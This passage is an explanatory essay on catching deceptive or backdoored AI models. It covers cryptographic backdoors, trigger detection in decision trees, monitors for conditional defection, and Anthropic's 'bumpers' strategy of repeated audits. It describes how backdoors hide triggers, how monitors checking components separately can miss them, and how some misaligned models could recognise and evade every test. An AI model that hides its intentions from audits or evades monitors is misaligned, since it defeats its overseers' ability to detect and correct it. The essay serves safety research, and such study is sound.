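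This strategy takes far too long to run in general, and for some families of functions no efficient strategy exists. The proof relies on two assumptions from cryptography: that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell it apart from another scrambled program of similar size with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, an efficient defender can't do noticeably better than guessing when the functions are logical circuits of moderate size. The attacker starts with a circuit that uses a secret key to produce random-looking answers. The backdoored circuit contains a version of the key that works for every input except the trigger, and a stored wrong answer for the trigger. Once scrambled, it looks like the original. A defender with the original key could detect the trigger immediately by checking the answer.

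Defence can be very fast for decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Suppose the input is a string of random bits, each question is about one bit, and the tree has at most 1,000 end points. A random input then has less than a one-in-a-million chance of needing 30 or more questions. If ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, the old and new trees must ask at least 60 questions in total about the trigger to give different answers, because otherwise they would disagree on too many inputs. The old tree almost certainly asks fewer than 30, so the new one must ask more than 30, which the defender can check by counting.

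This is encouraging for catching conditional defection, such as a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 before misbehaving. A monitor could examine the model's internal computation when the factors arrive and notice that the model has used a rarely active mechanism, so nobody has to guess the trigger or produce the factors in advance. Developers would then only need to block that one answer, provided they have a safe fallback.

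But a deceptive model's trigger comes from its training, and perhaps from its own reasoning about what developers can't fake, rather than from a random choice. Training new functions and taking a vote may also fail, because similar training produced the deceptive model. Christiano and colleagues therefore have more hope for methods that examine how the model reaches its answer, such as counting the questions in a decision tree. These methods can fail too, as in their example of a backdoored formula that differs from the ordinary one on a single input. When that input arrives, the inputs to each part of the formula look quite normal, so a monitor that checks the parts separately for unusual activity would miss it.

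Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, though a network could be hard to read in a looser sense. Developers also have access to the whole training process, which might reveal the trigger, as the original key would. Neither point shows that a monitor would work on a large model. A monitor would also need to be very accurate, because wrongly flagging one harmless request in 10,000 would interrupt 100,000 of the billion answers in the earlier example.

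### Several imperfect checks

Anthropic has based major parts of its safety research on a strategy that does not depend on such a guarantee. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) compares the strategy to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model as well as they can, then audit it several times with different methods, such as examining its internals and testing it with unusual prompts. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again. They continue to monitor the model after release. The author expects that about half a dozen well-built checks would catch any dangerously misaligned model with abilities around the level of human experts.

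The strategy "largely gives up on the ability to make highly-confident, principled arguments for safety", in the essay's words. Acceptability is a property of the model that holds on every input, whereas passing the checks shows only that they found nothing wrong with this model. The essay also requires developers to test whether a misaligned model could get past the checks, by having researchers who know every check try to build one. If they succeed, the checks need improvement, but if they fail, that is only weak evidence of safety, because there are many possible misaligned models that they didn't build.

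The argument is stronger if the checks are more independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of six checks misses 30% of misaligned models. If the misses are independent, about one misaligned model in 1,400 will pass all six. But if 5% of misaligned models can recognise and evade every kind of test, at least one in 20 will pass, however many similar checks the developers add. The essay argues that a model would find it hard to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its internal activity while researchers manipulate its inputs and activations. This is plausible for current models because they do much of their difficult reasoning in writing.

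Repeated attempts also weaken the checks by selecting for models that evade them. The size of this effect depends on how common misalignment is to begin with. Suppose the checks pass 90% of aligned models and 1% of misaligned ones. If half of all training runs produce misaligned models, only about 1% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 99% of runs do, more than half of the models that pass are misaligned. The essay suggests that developers could perhaps repeat the cycle thousands of times with excellent and varied checks, but that even a handful of attempts could defeat two or three checks.

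Like the intermittent inspections in Hubinger's 2020 overview, the bumpers strategy puts less pressure on a model to fool the checks than his training penalty does, but the model may become deceptive between audits.

In 2025 the essay's author said that developers had "not yet failed badly at alignment" and that researchers had seen almost no natural cases that thorough testing would clearly have missed. *Returning to ARC* starts from the view that current models are not aligned with what people intend, and Christiano mentions the attack on Hugging Face as the kind of behaviour that could scale up. He considers work on detection important but doubts that developers will always have a good response to what it finds, because they may penalise the bad behaviour and the model may learn only to avoid the penalty.

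The essay's author expects the strategy to become unreliable once models are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, because such models may get past the checks in ways no human tester would think of. Developers would then have to rely on earlier, trusted models to help find a better strategy. Christiano thinks there is a 70–80% chance that existing methods could in principle work all the way to broadly superhuman AI. He adds that even if they could, developers may well lose control by applying them badly.
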